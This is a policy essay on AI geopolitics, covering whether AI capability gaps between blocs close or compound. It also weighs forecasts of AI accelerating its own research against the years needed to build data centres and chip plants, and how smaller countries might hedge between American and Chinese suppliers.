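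Lags measured in months become even more misleading if the leader speeds up. Suppose a follower is eight months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and the follower continues at the old pace. A year later, the gap in capability is two and a half times as large. But the follower's models match what the leader had ten months earlier, so the measured lag has grown by only two months.

### Whether a lag closes or grows

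*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, models when an early lead in AI fades and when it compounds. In the model, two competing blocs differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap can affect the others. Better AI is easier to deploy, wide deployment produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

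The most important number is the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself. In an example where AI progress stalls, Sytsma sets this rate at −25 percent a year, which alone would halve the gap every 2.8 years. In an example where AI improves itself, the rate is +10 percent, which would double the gap every seven years.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In about a fifth of them, the follower caught up. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma let the rate for the technology gap range from −30 to +50 percent, so more than 60 percent of the simulations started with a gap that tended to widen.

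Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong attempt to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and growth prevented the 100-fold gap in only 12 percent of cases if AI was improving itself, compared with 93 percent if it was not. Acting earlier helped in both situations, especially when AI was improving itself. The model includes no third countries, and Malaysia or Kazakhstan could not restrict American hardware in this way. But if their bargaining power also shrinks as the gap grows, they too should use it early.

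### Forecasts and building times

Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

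The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. It may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of progress would take much more than doubling the speed of researchers, because they also need computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't provide. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. If experiments are the bottleneck, a developer with few chips gains less from the same assistance. Chinese developers are short of chips, so faster progress could well widen the frontier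 premium.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, reacted strongly to METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks.

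Others expect slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The next table compares some of these forecasts with build times. Sytsma gives ranges of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. The four-year figure for an allied frontier model is Leicht's estimate, as Reed reports it.

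| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, AI Futures Project's main forecast | 2027 |
| The same, on the group's slowest simple extrapolation | Mid-2028 |
| Superintelligence, Patel's forecast | By 2030 |
| A data centre begun in December 2026 opens | Early 2028 to mid-2032 |
| A frontier model project begun in December 2026 finishes | Late 2030 |
| A chip plant begun in December 2026 opens | Mid-2029 to mid-2033 |

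If the main forecast is right, no large project that a government starts now will be ready in time. Even the EU's gigafactories, for which bids are due in February 2027, could not open before the spring of 2028 at the fastest pace in Sytsma's range.

Forecasts of AI progress change much faster than anyone can build. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change in the three forecasters' timelines. The jump to 2027 came less than three months later. They had inferred a speed-up from METR's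 report, and even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of one that large by November at less than 4 percent.

These forecasts are also about AI research, and most businesses will take longer to feel the effects. But the US government could restrict a model as soon as it becomes good at hacking or weapons design. A country could therefore lose access to the best models years before they would have made much difference to its income.

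### If decisive AI arrives soon

If advanced AI is only a year or two away, one could argue that a country should align with the United States now. A Chinese alternative can't mature in that time, and American suppliers have nearly all the frontier compute that will exist by then. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If so, a country would want to be on good terms with the leader before access becomes scarce.

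Forethought, a research group, gives a reason to think access would be enough. AI has to be combined with factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and trusted brands to create value, and the owners of those things may keep most of the gains. A Thai manufacturer with the same AI as its American competitors could still profit from its factory, provided several AI companies competed for its business. A single supplier, or a government that controlled all the suppliers, could demand much more.

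The opposite conclusion is that alignment gains a country little, because a government with decisive AI may restrict its allies too. This happens in Chokepoint World, and the American order in June made no exception for allies. A patron also needs its partners' minerals, sites and votes less after it has won the race. Reed reports Leicht's warning that a dominant power might ask a country without economic leverage for land, a military base or a resource, and that the country could do little about it.

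The value of alignment depends on how much it improves a country's chance of keeping access to frontier AI. Suppose that access is worth 10 percent of a country's income. If an aligned country has a 60 percent chance of keeping it and a hedging country has a 40 percent chance, alignment is worth 2 percent of income. If the aligned country's chance is only 45 percent, alignment is worth 0.5 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the treatment of Singapore's chip buyers suggests that the difference in chances is smaller than American officials imply.

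If decisive AI arrives soon, a large Chinese cluster ordered today would probably come too late to help, and ordering it could provoke Washington in the meantime. Promises of future access may also be worth little, because a company can't honour them if its own government forbids it. A country that expects decisive AI soon will probably never be in a better position to bargain with Washington than it is now. It should therefore ask for things Washington can deliver immediately, above all chips that the country will own and keep on its own soil.

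### If progress is slower

Slower AI progress gives Chinese suppliers time to mature as a second source. Sytsma estimates that Chinese memory plants begun now could open between mid-2029 and mid-2033, which is too late to affect the poor forecasts for Huawei in 2028 but early enough for a country planning for the 2030s. Stanford FSI also thinks the United States has a limited and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads. Under these conditions, a country that agreed in 2026 to give up its Chinese options would have done so shortly before they became valuable.

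But time alone doesn't guarantee that followers catch up. Winter-Levy and Leicht note that latecomers caught up in past technological revolutions, but doubt that they will with AI. In Sytsma's simulations, 82 of the 2,024 cases that ended in a 100-fold gap involved no self-improving AI. In nearly all of those 82, the gap came from the leader reinvesting its extra income in hardware.

A long wait can also make it harder to leave the first supplier. BCG, a consultancy, says the American and Chinese technology stacks are becoming increasingly incompatible as each country tries to depend less on the other. Suppose a country spends $1 billion a year on software for American chips and clouds, and would have to redo a fifth of all that work to leave. Leaving would cost $1 billion after five years and $2 billion after ten, and by then most of its engineers would have worked with only one system.

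AI could offset some of this by making software cheaper to rewrite, as the experiments with coding agents suggest. But it can't quickly retrain a ministry's staff or cancel a fifteen-year contract. So a country that expects slow progress has more reason to keep a second supplier as an option, and it must spend some money every year to remain able to switch.

### The value of waiting

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it relies on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Small steps that keep several choices open avoid both problems more easily than large commitments do. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value".

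Suppose a government is choosing between an exclusive American contract and a mixed system. The contract is worth 100 if Washington keeps access open and 40 if it doesn't. The mixed system is worth 80 either way. If both outcomes are equally likely, the contract is worth 70 on average, so the government should choose the mixed system. But if it could wait a year and learn what Washington will do, it would pick the better option in either case and get 90 on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay itself loses less than 10.

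That chance is useless if the government learns what Washington will do only when the cut-off begins, or if the mixed system then takes five years to build. For this reason, Sytsma recommends "prepositioned options", which are preparations that let a government act quickly later. For example, a country can secure a site, permits and a grid connection before deciding whose chips to install. Some data centres take 5.5 years and others 15 months, partly because of permits and supply problems, so a country that has prepared has a better chance of the shorter time.

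The table compares such preparations with larger commitments. Apart from the building times, the entries are rough judgements.

| Step | Time needed | Cost of changing course |
|---|---|---|
| Store open models from several countries | Days | Almost none |
| Test a replacement model for each essential service | Weeks | Low |
| Put exit terms into contracts | Until the next renewal | Low |
| Buy reserve chips | Months, if licences arrive | Moderate, since chips lose value quickly |
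| Prepare a data centre site | A year or more | Moderate, since other users may want the site |
| Build a data centre | 1.25 to 5.5 years | High |
| Build a chip plant | 2.5 to 6.5 years | Very high |
| Sign a long exclusive contract | Months | High |

Every government should download each important model as it comes out, because developers may stop publishing their models. Storing them is cheap, since a hundred models the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on a few large hard drives.

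Reserve chips cost more, but they add to K, the supply that survives a cut-off by either power. At Epoch AI's assumed price, 1,000 Nvidia B300s cost $40 million. In normal times they could translate documents or digitise archives, and in an emergency they could run services for hospitals and the tax office. Washington has no reason to object if the country buys them with an American licence. As the chips age, newer open models can get more work out of them.

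Some large bets succeed. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that Taiwan would be worse off today without its investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s, as would China without its infrastructure for electric vehicles. They warn that countries which wait for complete certainty may act too late. But both examples are successes, and a fair test would also count governments that backed industries that failed. A small country can afford fewer such failures than China, so it has more reason to take the cheap steps first and to make a large bet only where it already has an advantage.

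Exclusive contracts need the most care, because a government can sign one in months and spend a decade trying to get out. At a minimum, they should let the customer leave without penalty if the supplier suspends service for any reason. How soon that right takes effect also matters. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so a clause that took effect after 30 days would not have applied.
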